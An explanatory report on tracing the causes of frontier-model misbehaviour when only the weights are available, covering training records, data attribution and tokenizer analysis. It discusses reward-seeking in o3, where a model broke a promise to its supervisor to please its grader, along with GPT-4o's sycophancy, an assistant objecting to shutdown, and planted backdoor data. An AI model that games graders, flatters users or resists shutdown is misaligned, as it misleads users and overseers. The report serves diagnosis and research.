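# Diagnosing a frontier model's misbehavior from its weights alone

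## What a developer has and a copy of the weights lacks

A large language model is a program that repeatedly predicts which word or piece of a word is likely to come next in a text, and in this way produces answers, computer code or commands to other software. Its behavior depends mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training and then leaves fixed. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, sometimes deceive users, cheat on tasks or show habits that nobody intended. To find out why, the developer can ask its staff and consult the developer records, which are the training data, the logs, the signals that rewarded some outputs over others, copies of the model from earlier in its training, and the staff's notes.

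A weights-only operator has a model's finished weights but no records to consult and nobody to ask. It can run the model, inspect it and train it further. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. Black-box access lets an auditor send queries and read the outputs. White-box access adds the model's inner workings. "Outside-the-box" access covers the methodology, code, documentation, data and internal test results. Most audits of leading systems have relied on black-box access, whereas a weights-only operator has complete white-box access but almost no outside-the-box access.

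### The numbers inside a model

A tokenizer first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token (its embedding) and passes these lists through a stack of layers, which multiply them by matrices of weights and mix information between tokens. The numbers the layers produce are called activations. The weights are the same for every text, but the activations differ from text to text and disappear when the computation ends unless someone saves them.

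Training changes the weights in small steps. At each step the model processes a batch of text, and a loss function measures how badly it predicted, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. The gradient then gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and the training program moves each weight the opposite way:

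w(t+1) = w(t) − η · ∇L(w(t), x(t))

Here w(t) stands for all the weights at step t, x(t) for the batch of text, ∇L for the gradient of the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Optimizers used in practice refine this rule with running averages of past gradients. Computing a gradient requires text as well as weights. An operator can compute one for any text they supply, but not for the batches the model was trained on, because they do not have that data.

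A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training, often with the optimizer's running averages so that training can resume from there. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents how the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence made six models, describes saving a checkpoint about every 250 steps. To limit storage, the team later deletes most of them and usually keeps one every 5,000 steps. Companies also call the finished file a checkpoint, though it is one only in the sense that training stopped there. For example, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a "checkpoint size" of 60.8 GiB for the larger of its two models.

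An engineer can change a finished model with little compute by leaving its weights alone and training a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. For a weight matrix W, the adapter consists of two thin matrices, B and A, and the adapted model uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, it contains about 26 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16, in which B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, contains about 164,000, or 0.6% as many. Anyone who receives the adapter as a separate file can see exactly what the fine-tuning changed. If the developer adds BA into W and ships only the sum, the recipient needs a copy of the original W to see the change.

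### How a frontier model is made

Developers settle the tokenizer before training the model. A common method, byte pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbors in a sample of text until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. The vocabulary has to come with the weights, since the model cannot process anything without it, but the sample of text remains with the developer.

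Pretraining, which comes next, trains the model only to predict the next token. It uses most of the computing power and gives the model most of its knowledge. The flagship model of *K2-Horizon*, with about 375 billion weights, trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. Mid-training, a second stretch of the same kind of training, used about 1.9 trillion tokens, chosen more carefully, to prepare the model for long documents and for work as an agent. The result is a base model, which continues documents well but is not yet an assistant.

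Pretraining leaves behind much more than the final weights. The K2 Team's published pretraining data fill 21.6 terabytes, against 758 gigabytes for the flagship's final weights. Across its six models, the team has also released 380 checkpoints, the logs of 58 training runs and 17 code repositories. The logs include training that the team discarded. While pretraining the flagship, the team rolled the run back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times, mostly because the loss had suddenly jumped. Near step 199,555 the loss rose from about 0.9 to about 18, and it jumped again after each restart from a nearby checkpoint until the team went back to step 196,000. The engineers' decisions therefore partly determined which stretches of training contributed to the final model, and only the records show which ones did.

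Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or agent. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it on demonstrations, which are requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers vary the order of these stages and add others. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts preference tuning between the two, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. For its flagship model, the K2 Team did reinforcement learning first and then fine-tuned on 330 billion tokens.

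For many kinds of misbehavior, a developer would probably look first at the records of post-training, which are the demonstrations, the tasks, the scoring code and the scored attempts. If the scoring code accepts a faked solution, training rewards faking, and the plainest evidence is the code together with the attempts it passed. Recent pipelines also produce intermediate models. The K2 Team trained five separate experts, in areas such as search and tool use, and merged their weights into one model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on two models, the larger with 1.6 trillion weights, describes training specialists for mathematics, coding and other fields, then training a single model to match their outputs. If one specialist had a fault, DeepSeek could test each of them separately, while someone with only the released weights could test only the combined model.

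Very few developers publish all this. The Allen Institute for AI did so early, releasing its first model, *OLMo* (2024), with more than 500 checkpoints and tools that show which data the model saw at each step. Ettinger and colleagues call the full set of stages, checkpoints, data and dependencies the "model flow". Even a very open release can be incomplete. The K2 Team offers the pipelines that generated its mid-training and post-training data but not the data itself, and rerunning them would presumably give similar examples, not the same ones. Those pipelines mainly used two other companies' models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, to write the fine-tuning tasks and demonstrations. If a fault came from that text, an investigator would have to trace it beyond the K2 Team's records to a model with hardly any public records.

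### Who ends up with the weights alone

The most common weights-only operator by far is the user of an open-weight release, a model whose weights a company has published for anyone to download. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for grading releases, requires only the architecture, the final weights and light documentation for its lowest grade.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models of August 2025 show what such a user gets. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the weights came with the tokenizer, software that puts conversations into the format the models expect, reference code for running them and some example tools. Both models had already been post-trained, and OpenAI did not publish the base models. The model card is exact about the architecture. The larger model has 36 layers, each with 128 "experts" (blocks of weights, only four of which process any one token). It stores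 most of its weights at 4.25 bits each, and its training took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. The card describes the pretraining data in a few sentences. The data were trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, filtered to remove hazardous material, especially on biological weapons, and the model's knowledge stops in June 2024. The announcement adds that the text was mostly English. OpenAI describes the post-training dataset as "a wide range of problems from coding, math, science, and more". It has not published a list of sources, a breakdown by kind of text or the training problems. Outsiders have since inferred a little more from the model's embeddings.

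Developers who release a model's weights usually disclose little about its pretraining. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 requirements on pretraining disclosure. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.19 requirements on average, and the 14 fully open ones met 16.07. None of the open-weight releases gave a breakdown of the data by subject, enough information to rebuild the data, or the training code. The 41 releases are a selected sample, and a release that failed a requirement may still have given a partial answer. But there is little sign of improvement, and the scores of successive DeepSeek releases fell from 6 to 3, ending with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) similarly finds model cards in general "typically insufficient to replicate these models".

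The user of an open release may have a public base model from the same family, which others may not have, but some open releases lack one. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the Chinese company Alibaba has not released a base model for Qwen 3 32B, its popular open-weight model.

What a thief gets depends on where the files were stored. Someone who copies a model from the servers that run it would likely also get the tokenizer and the inference code, because the weights are useless without them. The base model and the training data are stored elsewhere, so the thief would have to steal them separately. If the company sells access to the model, the thief can also read the model's public documentation. A buyer of stolen weights gets whatever the thief passes on, and may not know whether the thief altered the file or even which model it is.

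The successor to a dissolved team, such as a firm that buys a bankrupt laboratory's assets, could be much better off than an operator with only the weights, or no better off. It might inherit disks full of checkpoints and logs that nobody left can explain, or just a folder of weights. Developers can also have incomplete records in ordinary development. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) mentions DR Tulu, a research agent whose makers published their full training pipeline but started from an open-weight model whose pretraining data are not fully available, so they are weights-only operators for the training stages before their own.

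### Six tasks of diagnosis

"Diagnosis" covers several jobs that need different things, and it helps to keep them apart.

1. **Noticing a fault.** Somebody has to see that the model does something wrong. This is easy if it keeps bringing up goblins. It is hard for a hidden behavior, one that appears only in some contexts or that the model does not admit to when asked.
2. **Describing when it occurs.** Which inputs bring the fault on, how often, and in what form? For a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger in the input switches on, the answer is the trigger.
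3. **Locating it inside the model.** The investigator looks for the weights or patterns of activation that produce the behavior, such that changing them changes it.
4. **Explaining its cause in training.** Which data, rewards or decisions brought the fault about?
5. **Repairing it.** The fault should go and the model's abilities should stay.
6. **Checking the repair.** A fault may be gone, or it may only have stopped showing up in the tests that everyone now runs.

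*K2-Horizon* shows how a developer moves between these. On a set of tasks in a live command-line session, the team noticed its flagship model getting stuck, sending commands to interrupt or kill a program turn after turn. It defined a loop as five or more of these turns in a row. At the end of mid-training, 12.9% of attempts contained one. The team then ran the same tests on checkpoints from later stages and found that reinforcement learning had changed the form of the loops but not their frequency, and that they disappeared during the final fine-tuning. Anyone who can run the model could notice and count the loops, but finding out which stage removed them required the checkpoints.

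Repairing a model does not always require knowing why it misbehaves. Two of the team's small models, with 3.7 and 7 billion weights, tended to repeat themselves endlessly, which the team attributes to extensive training on long tasks. To fix this, the team briefly trained the models on pairs of outputs mined from their own loops. An outsider who didn't know the cause could have collected the same pairs.

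### Why the cause in training is a different kind of question

Five of these tasks concern the model's current state, which the operator can examine. But explaining what caused a fault involves the model's history, and different histories can lead to the same behavior.

Fine-tuning experiments have shown that different training data can produce the same misbehavior. As *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) recounts, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on insecure code made it misbehave far outside coding, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues then got the same effect with medical, financial and extreme-sports data. An operator who finds a broadly misaligned model therefore has at least four candidate histories, and the misbehavior alone doesn't identify the right one. Examining the model's internals may not either, since Soligo and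 colleagues found similar directions in the activations of independently fine-tuned models. Other traces may well differ, though. For example, a model fine-tuned on insecure code presumably still writes it.

Research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove a training example's influence from a model, has given the problem an exact form. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) starts from a log of a training run, which lists the weights at each step and the data that led to the next. A "forging map" swaps the data from one dataset for data from another and leaves every set of weights in the log as it was. The forged log counts as valid if each step still works out to within a small error ε:

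distance( w(t+1), g(w(t), x′(t)) ) ≤ ε

where g is the update rule and x′(t) the substituted data. If such a map exists, the same weights have two acceptable histories. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) draws the conclusion that a developer's claim to have unlearned something can be faked even when the standard is an exact match with a retrained model.

How often this could happen in practice is open to dispute. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) accepts that forging is algorithmically feasible but calls it "statistically brittle", because suitable batches are extremely unlikely to turn up in realistic data. That is a good objection to the worry about dishonest developers, but it helps the weights-only operator much less. The operator has only the final weights, and many more training histories will fit those than will fit every intermediate set of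 weights in the log, which a forger has to match.

A rough count also suggests that the weights cannot contain a full account of what went into them. The K2 flagship's 758 gigabytes come to about 6 trillion bits, or 0.4 bits for each of its 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens, and even very well-compressed text takes up more room than that. Most of the lost detail would not matter to an investigator, but in the fine-tuning experiments the training histories differ in exactly what an investigator wants to know.

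Some behaviors have no matching example in the training data. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* shows an image generator producing pictures of the cartoon character SpongeBob, although its carefully licensed training set contained none. Even someone who can search all the data may therefore find no example that explains a behavior.

A developer who suspects a dataset can use the records to return to a checkpoint from before the model saw it, retrain without it, and see whether the fault still appears. An operator with only the weights can run a weaker test by training a similar model on the suspected kind of data and seeing whether the fault develops. If it does, the operator has found a possible cause but still doesn't know whether the developer used that kind of data.

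## How developers trace a fault to its cause in training

Developers rarely publish how they found the cause of a model's misbehavior. One exception is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The habit was mostly harmless, but finding its cause took months and required several kinds of records.

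### The goblin investigation

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. Staff began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked them to include the word "goblin". Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and that of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time, but OpenAI looked again after mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4.

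This time the staff broke production traffic down by personality setting. ChatGPT then offered a "Nerdy" personality, set by a prompt instructing the model to be playful and to acknowledge the strangeness of the world. Nerdy conversations produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of the traffic. OpenAI points out that a habit that came from a general internet trend would have spread more evenly.

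The prompt's wording explained part of the pattern, but the habit seemed to grow from release to release, so staff suspected the training that taught models to follow personality settings. To check this, they needed outputs saved during reinforcement learning, together with their reward scores. Using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. Comparing outputs within a task matters because some tasks might both lead models to mention goblins and earn high scores for other reasons. OpenAI doesn't say how large the score differences were.

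The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it could not directly explain goblins in other conversations. OpenAI tracked mention rates over the course of training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rose by nearly the same proportion. Staff also searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing the two words. Further searching found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI attributes the spread to a loop in which the reward made creature words more common in the model's outputs, and some of those outputs then became fine-tuning data, which strengthened the habit.

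The link between the reward and the Nerdy goblins is the best-supported part of this account. The spread to other conversations is inferred from two rates that rose together, and OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" it. An otherwise identical training run without the reward would be the decisive test, but OpenAI does not report one.

GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction to the model's prompt in Codex to stop it from mentioning the creatures.

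Someone with only the weights of GPT-5.4 could have repeated the early steps. They could have counted goblins in a large sample of outputs, tried different prompts, and found that a nerdy prompt made goblins more frequent. They would have had no production traffic to point them to that prompt, although the nerdy setting was visible in the product. The later steps all depended on the developer's saved outputs, reward scores, mention rates during training and fine-tuning data. Without those records, they would know only that this model mentions goblins more when it is prompted to be nerdy. A badly designed reward, a batch of odd demonstrations, or a lot of pretraining text by people who like fantasy games could each explain that. GPT-5.5 would have been harder still to diagnose, because it had the same habit but not the setting that pointed to the cause.

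### A fault with several possible causes

A year earlier OpenAI had dealt with a more serious fault and identified its cause less precisely. In late April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Within days OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage and then restored the previous version, which was possible because it still had the weights. The rollback confirmed that the update had introduced the fault but did not show which part of the update was responsible.

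In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy to having "focused too much on short-term feedback". Within the week, it gave a longer account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested individually. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It calls this an "early assessment" and says only that each change "may have played a part".

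A combination of causes is hard to identify even with complete records. If a fault occurs only when two changes are made together, removing either one will fix it, and an investigator who tries removing only one will blame that one alone. A full test would train a model on every combination of the changes, which takes eight models for three changes and 32 for five, each with its own round of post-training. OpenAI does not report running such a test.

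The company also had no deployment test for sycophancy. Its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, and the only warning came from some expert testers who thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Someone who keeps the old versions of a model can still measure their sycophancy later.

### Comparing versions from one training run

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, worked with OpenAI on a study of this kind. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. They wanted to know whether the run had taught the model reward-seeking, or doing what it believes its grader rewards even when users or developers want something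 else. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the method and results.

Reward-seeking is hard to see, because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same checkpoint on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred, say, double quotation marks in code, while OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. The other copy's documents had the preferences the other way round. The researchers then compared how often the two copies used double quotation marks:

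gap = logit R(grader wants double, leadership wants single) − logit R(grader wants single, leadership wants double)

R is the share of outputs that use double quotation marks, and logit R is log(R / (1 − R)). Using the logit keeps the measure from flattening out when R is near 0 or 1. A positive gap means the copies followed the grader.

The team repeated this for three features of coding style and six pairs of authorities, using 36 fine-tuned copies at each of four checkpoints, or 144 in all. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. The gap changed comparatively little in pairs without the grader, such as users against leadership. These pairs are a useful control because their gaps would probably have grown too if the later checkpoints had simply been better at absorbing documents.

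The differences were larger in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. At the late checkpoint, a copy trained to believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for a copy trained to believe that the grader rewarded honesty. At the early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%.

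This is good evidence that reward-seeking grew during the run, but it comes from a single run, and on two of the four main coding evaluations the rise was smaller and less certain. Højmark and colleagues add that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because the fine-tuning might have failed to instill the belief. The comparison also shows when the change happened, but not which tasks or graders taught the model to behave this way. To learn that, someone would have to go through the run's records.

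An operator with only the weights could carry out most of this method. The researchers also applied it to two models with public weights, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, using LoRA fine-tuning, which takes little compute. But the operator would lack the early checkpoint. They could find the 87% and the 9% in a finished model, but would not know whether reinforcement learning had produced the difference or the model had started out that way.

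### Scoring individual training examples

A developer who has narrowed the search to a dataset may still face millions of examples. Data attribution methods score each example by how much it contributed to a given behavior. The obvious way to do this is to retrain the model without the example and see what changes, but nobody can afford to do that for every example. Influence functions, which statisticians devised in the 1970s, estimate the result from gradients. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, scaled them up to models with as many as 52 billion weights, using the formula

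influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

where

- θ stands for the model's final weights and z for a training example.
- f is a number that measures the behavior, such as the log-probability of a particular answer to a particular prompt, and ∇f(θ) is the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise it fastest.
- ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on z. Training on z pushes the weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign.
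- G is a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse gives more room to directions in which the weights can move without much harm to the model's other predictions.
- λI adds a small constant to the curvature so that the inverse always exists.

With N training examples, adding another copy of example z should change f by about influence(z)/N, and removing z should change f by about the same amount in the opposite direction.

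For a model with 52 billion weights, G would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, making it far too large to store, let alone invert. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its part of G from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. This made the inverse practical to compute, but the search still needs the gradient of every candidate example. Searching the whole pretraining corpus therefore costs as much as pretraining, which the team put at millions of dollars in 2023, and the developer has to pay that again for each new behavior.

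The team reduced this computation in two ways. They processed many queries together, and they scored only the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the query. The second method risks missing texts related to the query in meaning but not in wording. One of the team's examples, in which an assistant objects to being shut down, suggests that this would be a real loss. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential texts merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the objection. For the 52-billion-weight model, the most influential text was a scene from a science fiction novel in which a crew prepares to leave the computer Hal behind.

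The formula's derivation assumes that training has reached a unique best set of weights, which is not true of large language models. In practice it approximates a small adjustment around the final weights, so Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss larger reorganizations during training. They also scored only a fraction of the pretraining text and none of the fine-tuning data, although the assistant's reply came from a fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning caused the objection, their search could not have found that.

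An operator with only the weights can compute almost everything in the formula. They can even estimate G from substitute text, but they have no training examples to put in for z. (If they also have the base model, the weight difference can reveal something about the fine-tuning data.)

Methods that need less compute leave out the inverse Hessian used in influence functions. Gradient similarity compares the loss gradient for the queried output with the loss gradient for a training example z, using either the dot product ∇L(query) · ∇L(z) or the cosine of the angle between them. If the gradients point the same way, a training step on z should also have made the queried output more likely. TracIn computes the dot product at several saved checkpoints, multiplies each by the learning rate at the time, and adds the results, so that the score reflects the example's effect during training.

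Representation-gradient tracing uses a model's activations to compare training examples with a bad output. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes each example by a "signature" made of two lists of numbers from one layer of the model. The first is the activations at the last token of the prompt, which summarize what the model has read. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the response, which indicates how those activations would have to change to produce that response. A training example's score is the cosine similarity between its signature and that of the bad output. A signature contains thousands of numbers, while a full gradient contains billions.

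Li and colleagues tested this method on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, after mixing a small set of harmful or backdoored examples into their fine-tuning data. Of the 250 examples that the method ranked highest, at least 96.6% were planted, for every model and both kinds of fault. When influence functions were used on Llama 2, planted examples made up about 5% of the top ten for the backdoor and almost none of the top ten for the harmful behavior. The test was favorable, however, because the planted examples presumably resembled one another and stood out from the ordinary instructions around them. A method could therefore find them by similarity without measuring what caused the behavior. A reward that slightly favors creature words across hundreds of tasks would not produce a distinct cluster of examples like this.

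### Using checkpoints to follow the whole run

Checkpoints can also show what kinds of text mattered at different times. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, score an example by how far it moved the model toward its final weights:

contribution(x) ≈ 2Δ · (θ* − θ_c) − Δ · (θ_c′ − θ_c), with Δ = −η∇L(x, θ_c)

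Here θ* is the final model, θ_c and θ_c′ are the checkpoints saved just before and after the model saw example x, η is the learning rate, and Δ is the step that x alone would have caused. The first term is large when that step points toward the final weights. The second corrects for the size of the steps. A weights-only operator has θ* but none of the other quantities.

The team applied the measure to 18 configurations of Pythia, a family of small open models released with 154 checkpoints per run and the training data in the order it was used. Literary text contributed relatively more early in training, and science and computing text contributed relatively more later. To find out how much the gaps between checkpoints matter, the team reran three stretches of training for the smallest model and saved every step. The approximate scores correlated with the exact ones at 0.62 early in training,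 when the weights change fastest, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 late.

Nishida and colleagues also point out that the formula assumes plain gradient descent, which the Pythia models did not use. The measure concerns a model's general development, but a developer tracing a particular fault would need to score examples by their effect on a specific kind of text. When the team scored the same examples this way, using text from one subject area, the pattern depended heavily on the subject.

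### How reliable the scores are

Tests on language models have given mixed and often discouraging results. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions "consistently perform poorly in most settings". Yu, Wang and colleagues partly explain why in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026). They fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. When one document taught each fact, a widely used method called TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it recovered less than 10%. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Trouble with repeated facts is a serious weakness because repetition is normal in real training data.

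The loss function causes part of the trouble. If the model assigns probability p to the correct token, the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − p. Once the model has learned a fact thoroughly, p is close to 1, so the gradient nearly vanishes at the words it learned the fact from. Yu and colleagues removed this factor by using the loss −log(p / (1 − p)) instead, and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one case, these changes raised the share of correct documents from 1% to 100%.

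An ordinary keyword search did well throughout the tests of invented facts, because those facts contained distinctive words. OpenAI's search for goblins had the same advantage. Sycophancy would leave far fewer distinctive words to search for.

Even when a method picks out influential examples, deleting them may not help. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence functions to find the fine-tuning examples that most affected whether four small models declined to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting those examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in those examples worked much better, and better than rewriting the responses in random examples. The method is evidently useful for finding examples to rewrite when repairing a behavior. But if a model behaves much the same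 without an example, it's hard to say that the example caused the behavior.

Methods for tracing a fault to training data can disagree, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the one that supports the claim they want to make. A developer's statement that its data did not cause a fault is therefore more credible if several methods agree.

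Retraining is the final check on any of these scores, but two runs on the same data give different models if the starting weights or the order of the batches differ. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) compared the variance from this randomness with the variance from training on different subsets of the data. For a small image classifier, the variance from randomness was typically 3.4 times as large as the variance from the data. For two small language models it was 0.2 and 0.4 times as large, which is still far from negligible. Researchers usually compensate by training about five models on each subset, so a test with 100 subsets takes 500 training runs. Vary and colleagues found a statistical correction that achieves the same accuracy with a half to a fifth as many runs, but that is still far too many for a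 frontier model.

Restarting from a checkpoint takes less compute than retraining from scratch, but the result can depend on which checkpoint the developer picks. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers changed a small model's weights by a tiny amount, nominally one part in 100,000, and continued training. When they made the change at step 4,000, the altered and original runs were still making almost the same updates 200 steps later. The updates differed by nearly their full size when the change was made at step 2,000. This divergence may not change the behavior the developer cares about. But a developer who removes a suspect dataset, restarts from one checkpoint and sees the fault disappear should also restart a few times with the dataset left in, because the fault might have disappeared anyway.

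## What the tokenizer and weights reveal about pretraining and ancestry

An operator with only the weights cannot search the training data or return to an earlier checkpoint, but the tokenizer and embeddings carry traces of the text they were trained on. The rest of the weights can show whether the model descends from another model. If that ancestor is public, the operator can compare the two.

### Estimating the data mix from the tokenizer

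Byte pair encoding builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighboring tokens. It recounts the pairs after each merge, so the merge order shows which pair was most frequent in the tokenizer's training sample at every step. The 52nd merge in the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o joined a semicolon to a line break. That pair is rare in prose but ends many lines of code, so the sample must have contained a lot of code for the pair to be merged so early. The tokenizer normally applies its merges in the same order to split new text, so the ordered list comes with the weights. Companies often publish the list even for closed models so that customers can estimate what a query will cost.

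Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, showed how to work back from the order of the merges to the proportions of the text. Suppose the sample contained only English prose and code. Pair A occurs 30 times per thousand bytes of English and 5 times per thousand bytes of code, while pair B occurs 10 times in English and 40 times in code. If English made up a share e of the sample, and the tokenizer merged A first, then A was at least as frequent overall as B:

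30e + 5(1 − e) ≥ 10e + 40(1 − e)

This simplifies to 55e ≥ 35, so English made up at least 64% of the sample. Later merges narrow the range. Suppose the tokenizer merged B next, ahead of a pair C that occurs 15 times per thousand bytes in English and 20 times in code, and that the first merge left these counts unchanged. Then 10e + 40(1 − e) ≥ 15e + 20(1 − e), so English made up at most 80%. A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, and at each step it merged the most frequent pair in the text, which gives enough constraints to estimate the shares of more than a hundred categories.

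The operator does not have the developer's text and has to count pairs in samples of their own, such as some French web pages and some code from GitHub. These counts will be slightly off, and there may be no set of shares that satisfies every constraint. Hayase and colleagues therefore let the constraints be violated at a price, and look for the shares that keep the total violation smallest. This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem:

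minimize Σ v(t) + Σ v(p)

subject to v(t) + v(p) + Σ αᵢ · cᵢ(m, t) ≥ Σ αᵢ · cᵢ(p, t), for every step t and every rival pair p

where

- αᵢ is the share of category i. The shares cannot be negative and add up to 1.
- cᵢ(p, t) is how often pair p occurs in the sample of category i just before merge t, and m is the pair that the tokenizer merged at that step.
- v(t) and v(p) are the allowances for violations, one for each merge and one for each pair.

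The full program can have tens of billions of constraints. The solver starts with a few, finds the best shares, adds the constraints that those shares violate, and solves again until it finds no more violations. For a commercial tokenizer, this takes up to a day on ordinary processors.

To measure the method's error, the team chose its own data mixtures and trained 100 tokenizers on each kind. The table shows the results converted to the typical error of an estimated share, in percentage points.

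| Text the tokenizer learned from | Typical error | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 natural languages | 0.015 | 12 |
| 10 programming languages | 0.07 | 12 |
| 5 domains (web, books, Wikipedia, academic papers, code) | 1.3 | 20 |
| 10 natural languages, with pairs counted in a different kind of text | 1.7 | 12 |

The last row is probably the best guide to real use, because an operator studying a commercial tokenizer can only guess what kind of web pages or code the developer used. In that test, the tokenizers were trained on web pages, but the team counted pairs in Wikipedia. This mismatch made the error more than a hundred times as large. An error of a couple of points is still small enough to tell a multilingual tokenizer from an English one.

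The method's estimates for commercial tokenizers mostly matched what was publicly known and added specific percentages. GPT-2's tokenizer was trained on text estimated to be 99% English. The estimate for GPT-3.5's tokenizer is 63% code and only 3% non-English text. For GPT-4o's tokenizer, it is 39% non-English text, with 68 languages each making up at least 0.1% of the data. The tokenizer Anthropic used for its first two generations of Claude was trained on data estimated to be about 58% code.

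The estimates for books are harder to believe. The estimated share of books was between 7% and 26% for every tokenizer, including GPT-2's, although OpenAI had not deliberately put books in that model's training data. OpenAI did find some books there, so part of the estimate may be right. But different kinds of English share most of their vocabulary, which makes them the hardest categories to separate, and the solver could easily count carefully edited web pages as books.

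### When the tokenizer's data are not the model's data

The method estimates the tokenizer's training data, which may differ from the model's. Meta reported that the pretraining data for its first Llama model was 4.5% books and about 82% web pages. Hayase and colleagues estimate that the tokenizer's training data was 23% books and 11% web pages. They suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mix, with more books.

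Developers also reuse tokenizers. GPT-3 uses GPT-2's tokenizer, and GPT-4 uses GPT-3.5's. Meta built Llama 3's tokenizer by copying 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's tokenizer and adding 27,744 new ones, so most of the merges reflect text that OpenAI chose. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use the tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o more than a year earlier. Applying the method to gpt-oss would give an estimate of 39% non-English text, although OpenAI describes the models' training text as mostly English.

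The merges also contain no information about post-training, which happens after the tokenizer is fixed, so even an accurate estimate would seldom explain a fault. It might help explain why a model writes poor Hindi, but it could not reveal the post-training reward behind OpenAI's goblins.

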